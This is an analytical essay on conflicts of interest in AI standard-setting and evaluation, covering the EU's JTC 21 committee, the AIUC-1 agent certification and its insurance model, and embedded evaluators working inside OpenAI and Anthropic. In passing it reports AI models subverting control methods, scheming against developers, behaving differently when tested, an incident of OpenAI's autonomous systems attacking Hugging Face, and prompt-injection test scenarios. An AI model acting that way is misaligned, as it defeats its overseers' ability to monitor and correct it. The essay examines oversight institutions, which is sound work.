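CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee. It added people whom others had named as members and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. It identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

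Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number above 300. If there were exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who was missing from the list. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may well advertise their membership more than academics do, because they need to attract clients.

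The Commission conceded that industry supplied most of the participants, so the exact figure matters less. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's input, and said that civil society had more experts in this work than in work on other safety laws. This defence has some merit, because few people outside the companies that build large AI systems have tested one at scale, and a committee without industry's experts might write requirements that nobody can meet. But a committee can take evidence from those experts without giving them most of the seats.

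Only the national standards bodies can vote on the drafts. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote. A multinational, by contrast, can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegations must present the position their national committee has agreed, though they can help shape it beforehand.

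Counting members may even understate the influence of large companies, since many members do little. An officer of one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Most of the people interviewed were critics of the process, several of them anonymous, so the interviews are better evidence of how large companies can influence a standard than of how often they do.

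### The fight over 42001

JTC 21 needed a standard for how AI companies manage quality. According to an expert who took part, large American technology companies pushed hard for it to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 was also the editor for the corresponding item at JTC 21.

A company that already followed ISO 42001 would have saved money if Europe had adopted the standard. But ISO 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The Commission also objected that ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO's definition, a company might have weighed harm to the public against its own profits.

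JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The dispute delayed this part of the work by more than a year. Consensus protected the standard here, partly because the objectors could cite the Act. In a field with no such law, they would have had a weaker case against an existing international standard.

The Commission also checks the finished standards before they take legal effect. It used EY to assess earlier standards in other fields, but after Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that EY had people on the committee, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess these. The European Commission (2025) said that several of its officials were following the drafting, more than usual.

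Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission should have required CEN and CENELEC to publish the names of JTC 21's members and the interests those members represent. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and the Commission has replied. Publishing the names would take little effort and would let outsiders check the balance of interests without searching LinkedIn.

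The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, and they are at least a year late. The quality-management draft went out for public comment in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to get the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that won its vote at the comment stage could skip the usual final vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by December the committee had a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments, though the dates could still change.

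These shortcuts weaken the safeguards. Anyone in a member country may still comment on a draft, but a short deadline for resolving comments favors companies with full-time standards staff. Skipping the final vote removes a chance to object to late changes. The delay also leaves companies that want to comply with the Act unsure exactly what it will require.

### Insurers open a laboratory

Insurers and manufacturers have different interests in standards, because insurers pay when a product causes damage. In 1894, William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers. Electric lighting was new, and bad wiring was burning down buildings that the insurers covered. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested products, wrote safety standards for them and let manufacturers display its mark on products that passed.

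Early UL had good reason to be strict, since the insurers who funded it would pay for the fires if it approved a dangerous lamp. As it grew, it came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. This put it in much the same position as other certifiers, except that it also wrote the standards.

UL has since separated standards writing from testing. In 2022, it split into a non-profit research institute, a non-profit standards body called UL Standards & Engagement, and a company called UL Solutions, which sells testing, certification and advice. UL Solutions listed in New York in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares but kept a majority of the votes. The people who write the standards no longer work for the testing business, but their organisation still has a large financial stake in it. A requirement for an extra test could earn UL Solutions more money and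 make the standards body's shares more valuable.

### AIUC-1 and the money around it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wants to do for AI agents what UL did for electrical goods. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds or sending emails, with little human supervision. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was previously chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

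AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A certificate lasts a year, with fresh technical tests every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, those tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, such as hiding a malicious instruction in a document the agent will read. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has an interest in a standard that requires such tests.

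| Step | Who does it | Who earns or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies and their security chiefs | AIUC publishes it openly and earns from the later steps |
| Approving auditors | AIUC | Approved auditors gain a new service to sell |
| Reviewing the evidence | An approved auditor, which the agent's vendor chooses | The auditor earns a fee and hopes for repeat business |
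| Testing and certifying the agent | AIUC | AIUC earns from certification |
| Selling and pricing insurance | AIUC, on behalf of a licensed insurer | AIUC earns commission, and the insurer earns the rest of the premium |
| Paying claims | The licensed insurer | The insurer loses money, and AIUC may lose part of its commission |

This section's account of how auditing and testing are divided comes from *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Zeltser. Mindgard describes the auditor as having more responsibility for the tests. Mindgard also says that AIUC prices and sells policies for a licensed insurer but is not one itself, and it names Beazley as a partner.

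AIUC both approves the auditors and issues the certificates for AIUC-1. ISO's rules for accreditation bodies would not let one organisation do both, but they don't apply here because AIUC-1 is outside the ISO system.

Vendors also helped write AIUC-1. Mindgard lists Microsoft, Cisco, UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was also the first company to earn the certificate. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company bought an AIUC policy covering data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. A month earlier, a revision of AIUC-1 had added requirements for voice agents. A standard for voice agents needs advice from people who build them, and there is no evidence that ElevenLabs used its position as M&M did. But a rival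 voice company would reasonably want to know who drafted those requirements.

Buyers of AI agents also have a say, through a consortium of corporate security chiefs. They are a useful counterweight because they gain nothing from a certificate that any vendor can get. AIUC also revises its standard every quarter, while JTC 21 has taken years to produce drafts. Quarterly revision suits a fast-changing technology but leaves little time for public comment or appeals.

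### The accountants join in

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced what they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The joint offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

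SOC 2 would bring a licensed accountant into the process, but the accountant's duties of independence and peer review would not apply to AIUC. The AICPA's guidance on tool providers could become relevant if AIUC sends auditors a large share of their clients, because an auditor might then hesitate to report that an AIUC test had missed something. The AICPA writes the code that would govern such a case, and it now has an interest in the success of AIUC's certificate.

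Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the first auditor AIUC approved, praised the joint offering in Fortune the following month. She also argued in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that assessors should disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work. The article has a note above it disclosing that her firm sells the kind of services it discusses. Desai wrote that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews. Her point does not apply directly to AIUC, which wrote the requirements rather than any client's controls. Still, if an agent passes AIUC-1 and then causes serious harm, AIUC would have to ask whether its own standard was at fault.

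### Does an insurer want strict standards?

Kvist argues that insurance gives everyone a financial reason to reduce risk. A vendor whose agent passes the audit could get better terms, much as a driver pays less for a car with airbags. AIUC's founders also say that AIUC has a reason not to certify bad agents, because it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. This is their answer to critics, including Zeltser, who compare AIUC with the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the agencies did not have to pay investors when a AAA security defaulted.

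How much AIUC would lose by certifying a careless vendor depends on its contract with the insurer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency certifies such a vendor and sells it a policy for $100,000. The agency keeps $15,000 as commission and passes $85,000 to the insurer, which can expect to pay $135,000 in claims. The insurer loses $50,000 on average, so it would rather the vendor had failed certification. If the agency also receives 10% of the insurer's profit across all its policies, this sale reduces that payment by $5,000, but the agency still gains $10,000. Its share of the profit would have to exceed 30% before it lost money on the sale. If it also made $20,000 from certifying the vendor, the share would have to exceed 70%.

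The agency does have a longer-term reason to be careful, because an insurer that keeps losing money will end the contract, and with it the agency's future commissions. Those commissions act as DeAngelo's bond, with the insurer in place of the other clients. The bond should work well for car insurance, where thousands of claims a year soon reveal a bad standard. AI agents have a short history, and many of them run on the same few models, so a fault in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once after several years with few claims. Until then, the agency and the insurer would have little evidence that the standard was too weak.

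An insurer also cares only about losses its policy covers, up to the policy's limit. If an agent discriminates against job applicants and the policy excludes discrimination claims, the insurer pays nothing. AIUC-1 has a section on harm to society, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy its requirements. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which agent to certify and which of its tools to include.

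Insurers put some pressure on companies. Rosanes (2026), in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*, reports that firms without documented oversight of their AI have been refused cover. But documents are easier to produce than safe systems, as the Delve affair suggests. Aon, which launched the assessment tool Rosanes describes, is a broker that earns money by arranging insurance.

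AIUC also wants more companies to use AI agents. Dattani told LRQA, another audit firm that works with AIUC, that the standard gives companies what they need "to move from pilot to deployment with confidence". A company that wants agents to spread quickly may set a standard that most serious vendors can meet within a few months. Such a standard could still make agents safer if the alternative is no testing.

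Kvist compares AIUC with the independent bodies that crash-test cars. The best-known one in America, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is funded by car insurers as a group, usually buys the cars it tests from dealers, and sells neither insurance nor certificates to carmakers. If it gives an unsafe car a good rating, it earns no commission and its funders pay for the injuries. AIUC's income depends much more on the companies it judges.

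An insurer's interest in strict standards may not lead to good ones either. Hardin, who wrote the letter against Hydrolevel's probe, was an executive vice president of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which had every reason to want safe boilers. His reading of the code was stricter than the code itself, and it helped M&M, the dominant manufacturer. ITT, which held a controlling interest in Hartford, bought M&M within the year.

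AIUC could strengthen its case by bearing a fixed share of the losses on the agents it certifies and publishing the figure. The Dodd-Frank Act takes a similar approach to securities like the CDOs that failed in 2008. Firms that package loans into such securities must generally keep at least 5% of the credit risk.

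## AI evaluators working inside the companies they assess

AIUC certifies AI agents, many of which run on models from a few frontier AI developers, but the developers are harder for outsiders to examine. In September 2026, leaders of several developers called for independent evaluators to work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached agreements with outside groups. These evaluators work for other organizations, unlike the Boeing staff who approve Boeing aircraft. But they need the developer's permission to enter, and some sell products that a developer might buy.

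### The old terms and the September promises

Until recently, a developer usually gave evaluators access to a nearly finished model shortly before releasing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms. OpenAI offered all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some declined. The compensation never depended on the results. But OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever the assessors published, saying this was to protect confidential information and check facts. Excerpts from its contracts call the assessor a "Supplier" and treat both the assessor's work and the contract terms as confidential, so an assessor under such a contract could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

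METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team looks after the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to reconcile with an independent report, even if the review changed nothing.

Testing a finished model also misses much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo gives the example of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked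 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic would start without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

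Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, and that difference matters more than whether the supervisor works on site.

Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept such delays so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. A delay also lets the company announce a fix on the same day the public first hears of the problem.

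### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has an agreed task and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's broader pledge.

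*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms under which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will work inside the company. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many records from earlier training and testing. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

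Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a very broad category for work done inside a private company. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that can also hear disputes over access and redactions. One body outside OpenAI's management should therefore see everything Transluce finds, including anything withheld from the public.

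OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to look for ties to its competitors, which could hurt it, but much less reason to object to an evaluator who hopes to work there one day. Screening by the audited party is therefore a poor substitute for screening by the assessor. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period would help most if it kept OpenAI from hiring an assessor's staff soon after they had judged its work.

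Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control, including whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo says OpenAI may remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Applying this rule would still require someone to judge why OpenAI wanted a passage removed.

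Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At Boeing, a delegate's worry about MCAS never reached the FAA. An OpenAI employee with a similar worry might hesitate to raise it if the company had to hear about the conversation first.

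Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

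Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The outlet reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

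These complaints also show an improvement, because the terms of OpenAI's earlier contracts were confidential. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can also explain its limits. Readers can then discount a reassuring report if the evaluators never saw the most important evidence. But being allowed to complain does not give evaluators the missing evidence, and a developer might accept some criticism of its access rules more readily than criticism of its models.

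### What the four assessors sell

All four assessors depend on OpenAI for access, but their other interests differ.

| Assessor | What it offers | Ties to AI developers | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluations | Staff friendships; a research centre shared with some developers' staff | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave | Computing and workspace from OpenAI for the pilot | Review OpenAI's own tests of its models |
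| Apollo Research | Watcher, a monitoring product | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Check whether models subvert controls and whether this would be detectable |
| Goodfire | A platform for analysing the inside of models | Investment from Anthropic; reported takeover interest from OpenAI | Help to monitor and debug training |

METR has no monitoring product at stake in its findings. Its main OpenAI task covers a single run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR also works inside Anthropic, so a dispute with one company would not end all its embedded work. But DeAngelo's argument depends on an auditor having many clients, and only a few companies train frontier models.

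METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself if its staff had to meet the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had dated or lived with. Such ties create what IESBA calls a familiarity threat, which refusing payment does not remove.

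METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), has a sensible test for such ties. Staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading the disclosure. This is close to the SEC's idea of independence in appearance. Its weakness is that METR's own staff must imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who share an office with AI researchers may find the arrangement more normal than an outsider would.

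METR's recent reports are some evidence of independence in fact, though readers can judge only the findings it published. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI watched its AI agents, and OpenAI still chose METR as an embedded assessor the next month. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. According to NPR, that report led to calls for new regulation, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to seek.

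Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, co-founded AIUC, whose investors include an Anthropic co-founder. There is no evidence that this tie has affected METR's work on Anthropic, but METR's own test is one in which it asks staff to write down this kind of relationship when a board member has any part in an assessment.

Transluce lists Docent on its website as a product and describes its tools as open and accessible. Its agreement lets it use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's staff adopted Docent, the next assessment could include a system that relied on Transluce's own software. That would matter more if OpenAI paid for Docent, but a self-review threat can arise even when a tool is free.

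Apollo Research most closely resembles the hypothetical firm that sells monitoring software and then assesses monitoring. Its website has a banner inviting visitors to try Watcher, its monitoring product, even on the page announcing the OpenAI pilot. One of Apollo's questions is whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. If OpenAI were a Watcher customer, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient. If it were not, Apollo could have a reason to exaggerate the problem, because a report that existing monitoring is inadequate would be good publicity for any company that sells monitoring.

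Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI raises a smaller concern. The two organisations jointly tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo looked for weaknesses in these methods, which is much closer to auditing than to advising. But its researchers have now worked with their OpenAI counterparts for some time, and their new assignment partly overlaps with the earlier research.

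### Goodfire between two rivals

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Its role differs from that of an ordinary assessor. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement, Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse OpenAI's models. Their main objective is to help monitor and debug training and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work proceeds.

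Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The rules for certifiers and accountants keep this kind of work separate from judging. Goodfire breaks neither set of rules, because it is not issuing a certificate or an audit opinion. The work may also be very useful, since few outsiders can look inside a model during training. But calling Goodfire an "assessor" alongside METR and Transluce may lead the public to expect a verdict on OpenAI, when Goodfire mainly gives OpenAI advice.

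Goodfire has an interest in the results because it uses its own platform for the work. A discovery that no other method could have made would advertise the platform, while a null result might suggest that the platform had missed something. If OpenAI changes its training on Goodfire's advice, any later Goodfire assessment of that training would pose a self-review threat. Another interpretability team could reduce the problem by checking a sample of the findings with different tools.

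Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The public announcements confirm the investment and the agreement with OpenAI but do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

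The tie to OpenAI is less certain. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. If the report is right, the refusal is a sign that Goodfire values its independence, or at least that its owners hope for something better. The two companies could still hold talks later.

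These two ties may not cancel out, even if Anthropic's stake encourages harshness towards OpenAI and a possible sale encourages leniency. Suppose Anthropic still held 2% of Goodfire, an invented figure. A $5 billion sale to OpenAI would bring Anthropic $100 million, so as a shareholder it would want Goodfire to keep OpenAI interested, though as a competitor it might prefer a damaging report. Outsiders can't tell which interest would prevail, or whether Goodfire's researchers think about either.

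The possible sale is the larger concern, because it would be worth far more than any plausible assessment fee. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has reason to show OpenAI's researchers how useful it is. That probably encourages good debugging, but it is a weaker incentive to tell the public that OpenAI's training has gone badly wrong.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators have started to write rules for their own independence. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce plans to use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot, and METR used the checklist in a May 2026 report on frontier risks.

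Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider (the developer of the system being evaluated) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This would rule out an evaluator that the developer owned outright, but it does not expressly rule out one controlled by the developer's competitor.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. This includes any shares a competitor holds in the evaluator (2.4(3)) and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor (2.4(5)). The evaluator must tell readers about such ties but is not required to remove them, so it can continue the evaluation.

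The AI Evaluator Forum took a firmer position on payment and commercial ties in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several of Transluce's leaders. Under the letter's conditions, embedded evaluators should accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings, should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, and should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies.

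The last condition is the closest that AI evaluation has come to the bans on non-audit services that followed Enron. But the letter does not define "significant", so an evaluator could sell a developer monitoring software and argue that the contract was small. The European Union caps auditors' other fees at a percentage of the audit fee, which would not work for an evaluator like Transluce that charges no such fee. A cap based on the evaluator's total income would make more sense.

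It is also unclear which AI companies an evaluator would have to avoid doing business with. Read literally, the condition covers trade with frontier AI companies in general, so an evaluator that assesses OpenAI might have to stop selling to Anthropic as well. A narrower reading would cover only trade with the company under assessment. The broad reading would do more to prevent an assessor from favouring its customers over their rivals, but a company like Apollo would lose many of the most obvious buyers for a monitoring product.

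Under the same literal reading of the letter, Anthropic's shares in Goodfire could be a problem even when Goodfire assesses OpenAI, because Anthropic is a frontier AI company. This depends largely on whether "owned" includes a minority stake. The letter is therefore stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1 about stakes held by rivals, but it is a public appeal that nobody enforces.

OpenAI's pilot falls short of other parts of the letter. The signatories wanted access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, which Transluce says it will not have. They wanted redactions to be time-limited and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, but OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove other non-public information. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, which described these conditions as necessary for credibility, and his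 organisation accepted less two months later. Transluce calls the pilot a first step towards a broader assessment in 2027, and a limited look inside OpenAI may be better than none. But developers have little reason to meet the letter's minimum conditions next time if its own signatories waive them.

### Former employees and job offers

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has published two critiques of the forum. The first, in late November, traced how money and staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he examined in the second critique, published on 3 December.

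Bak-Coleman is right that section 2.4(5) of AEF-1 is narrow. It covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so an evaluator could truthfully answer "No" about someone who left the developer last month or was about to join it. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. ISO's wait for certifiers is shorter, at two years, but the AEF-1 question doesn't cover any past period.

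He gives three examples. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. OpenAI lists a researcher who had consulted for it as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, and that researcher later helped write a Transluce report evaluating the same model. METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, credits a former OpenAI employee, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job.

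The first example is the most troubling, because a prospective employee has a direct reason to please the company. In METR's favour, Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, so METR seems to have told readers about them without being specifically asked. "No" was the correct answer to the checklist's question, and the fault lies mainly in the question. Disclosure doesn't settle whether METR should have taken the person off the assessment. A reader who learns that one member of a team was negotiating a job cannot work out which sentences that person influenced.

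The consultant's case is closer to a self-review threat. Someone who contributed to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's safety might be slow to notice what that account had missed. The risk depends on how much the earlier work overlapped with the later evaluation. The former employee could be biased for or against the company, since people leave jobs on both good and bad terms.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 can fairly be read as requiring evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, whether or not a question mentions it. But Bak-Coleman claims that AEF-1 has no specific question that would catch these cases. This is a weakness if Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore are right about unconscious bias, because an evaluator who sincerely believes that an old job does not affect their judgement may never think of it as a conflict. A question about the last four years would require an answer whatever they believed.

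Changing the question would have little downside, because it would add disclosures without excluding anyone. A four-year ban on former employees would have a much larger one. Developers employ many of the people who know how frontier models are trained, so a strict ban could leave assessment teams with no one who understood the evidence. A shorter ban on assessing one's former team, and an immediate ban on assessing a company while discussing a job there, would avoid most of this loss of expertise.

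### Rivals, relatives and donors

The text also supports Bak-Coleman's point about rivals. Section 2.2 would let Anthropic control an evaluator that assessed OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed Anthropic's shares under section 2.4(3). He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which write guidelines for doctors. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if that company makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie may discuss the recommendations it affects but may not vote on them.

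That rule would suit AI evaluation quite well. Goodfire could still contribute its knowledge of what happens inside OpenAI's models, while people without its financial ties wrote the overall conclusion. But the rule works only where several assessors reach a conclusion together, and OpenAI has given its four assessors separate tasks.

The checklist can also miss conflicts that involve relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. He argues that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. The general duty to disclose arguably should, but that would again depend on the founder's own judgement.

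Bak-Coleman's broader objection is that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. Many of the forum's members belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators' ties to the movement on other grounds.

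Such a donor may not influence an evaluation. Donors usually do not see the draft, and many donors to AI safety want evaluators to be strict. Some have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally. Bak-Coleman expects this argument and replies that the funding structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assessed those companies.

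Moody's appears to have rated companies more generously when its own large shareholders had invested in them, which suggests that his concern is reasonable. The effect could be much weaker for AI evaluators, because shareholders have more power over a company than donors have over a charity, and they share its profits. Nobody has run a comparable study of AI evaluators and their donors. Disclosing large donors' holdings would make such a study possible and would burden the evaluators only slightly.

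An evaluator that gave up all money connected with AI wealth would need other funding, and payment by developers creates a more direct conflict. A central fund or government grant could avoid both problems, though someone would have to decide who received the money. For now, charitable money is probably less harmful than payment by developers, as long as readers can see where it comes from.

### The next invitation

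Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 also cannot deal with a developer's power over future access. In his example, the evaluator worries that a critical report will mean no further invitations. This worry would remain even if the evaluator had no shares, no fee and no former employer in the industry, and every answer on the checklist were honest.

OpenAI's pilot openly creates this incentive. Transluce expects to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details. They will presumably do so while Transluce is writing its report on the pilot or soon after OpenAI has read it. METR also has only a preliminary agreement for its second assessment. OpenAI says it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", which is encouraging if access will grow regardless of what the assessors find. But an assessor with bad news could take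 it to mean that further access depends on favourable findings.

For a non-profit evaluator, G in the inequality derived from DeAngelo would be the value of everything it hoped to learn on its next visit, rather than profit. People who believe that AI could be catastrophic may care about that more than about money. They might sincerely decide to soften one report so that they could keep their access and prevent something worse. Dependence on future access is particularly awkward because the evaluators most committed to safety may feel it most strongly.

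The September letter acknowledges part of the problem. It asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions, and calls for funding that continues after a critical report. It does not expressly require developers to invite the same evaluator back. Such a requirement would be hard to write because a developer can have honest reasons for choosing someone else, such as the evaluator's careless work or a new subject that needs different skills.

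A fixed term would be easier to write. If OpenAI agreed at the start that Transluce could return in 2027 with specified access, Transluce would risk much less by writing a harsh report on the pilot. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore proposed the same remedy for auditors, and it need not involve any payment. The agreement would still need an exception for serious misconduct, and someone other than OpenAI's management should decide when it applied. The Safety and Security Committee, which already hears Transluce's disputes, could do this, although it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

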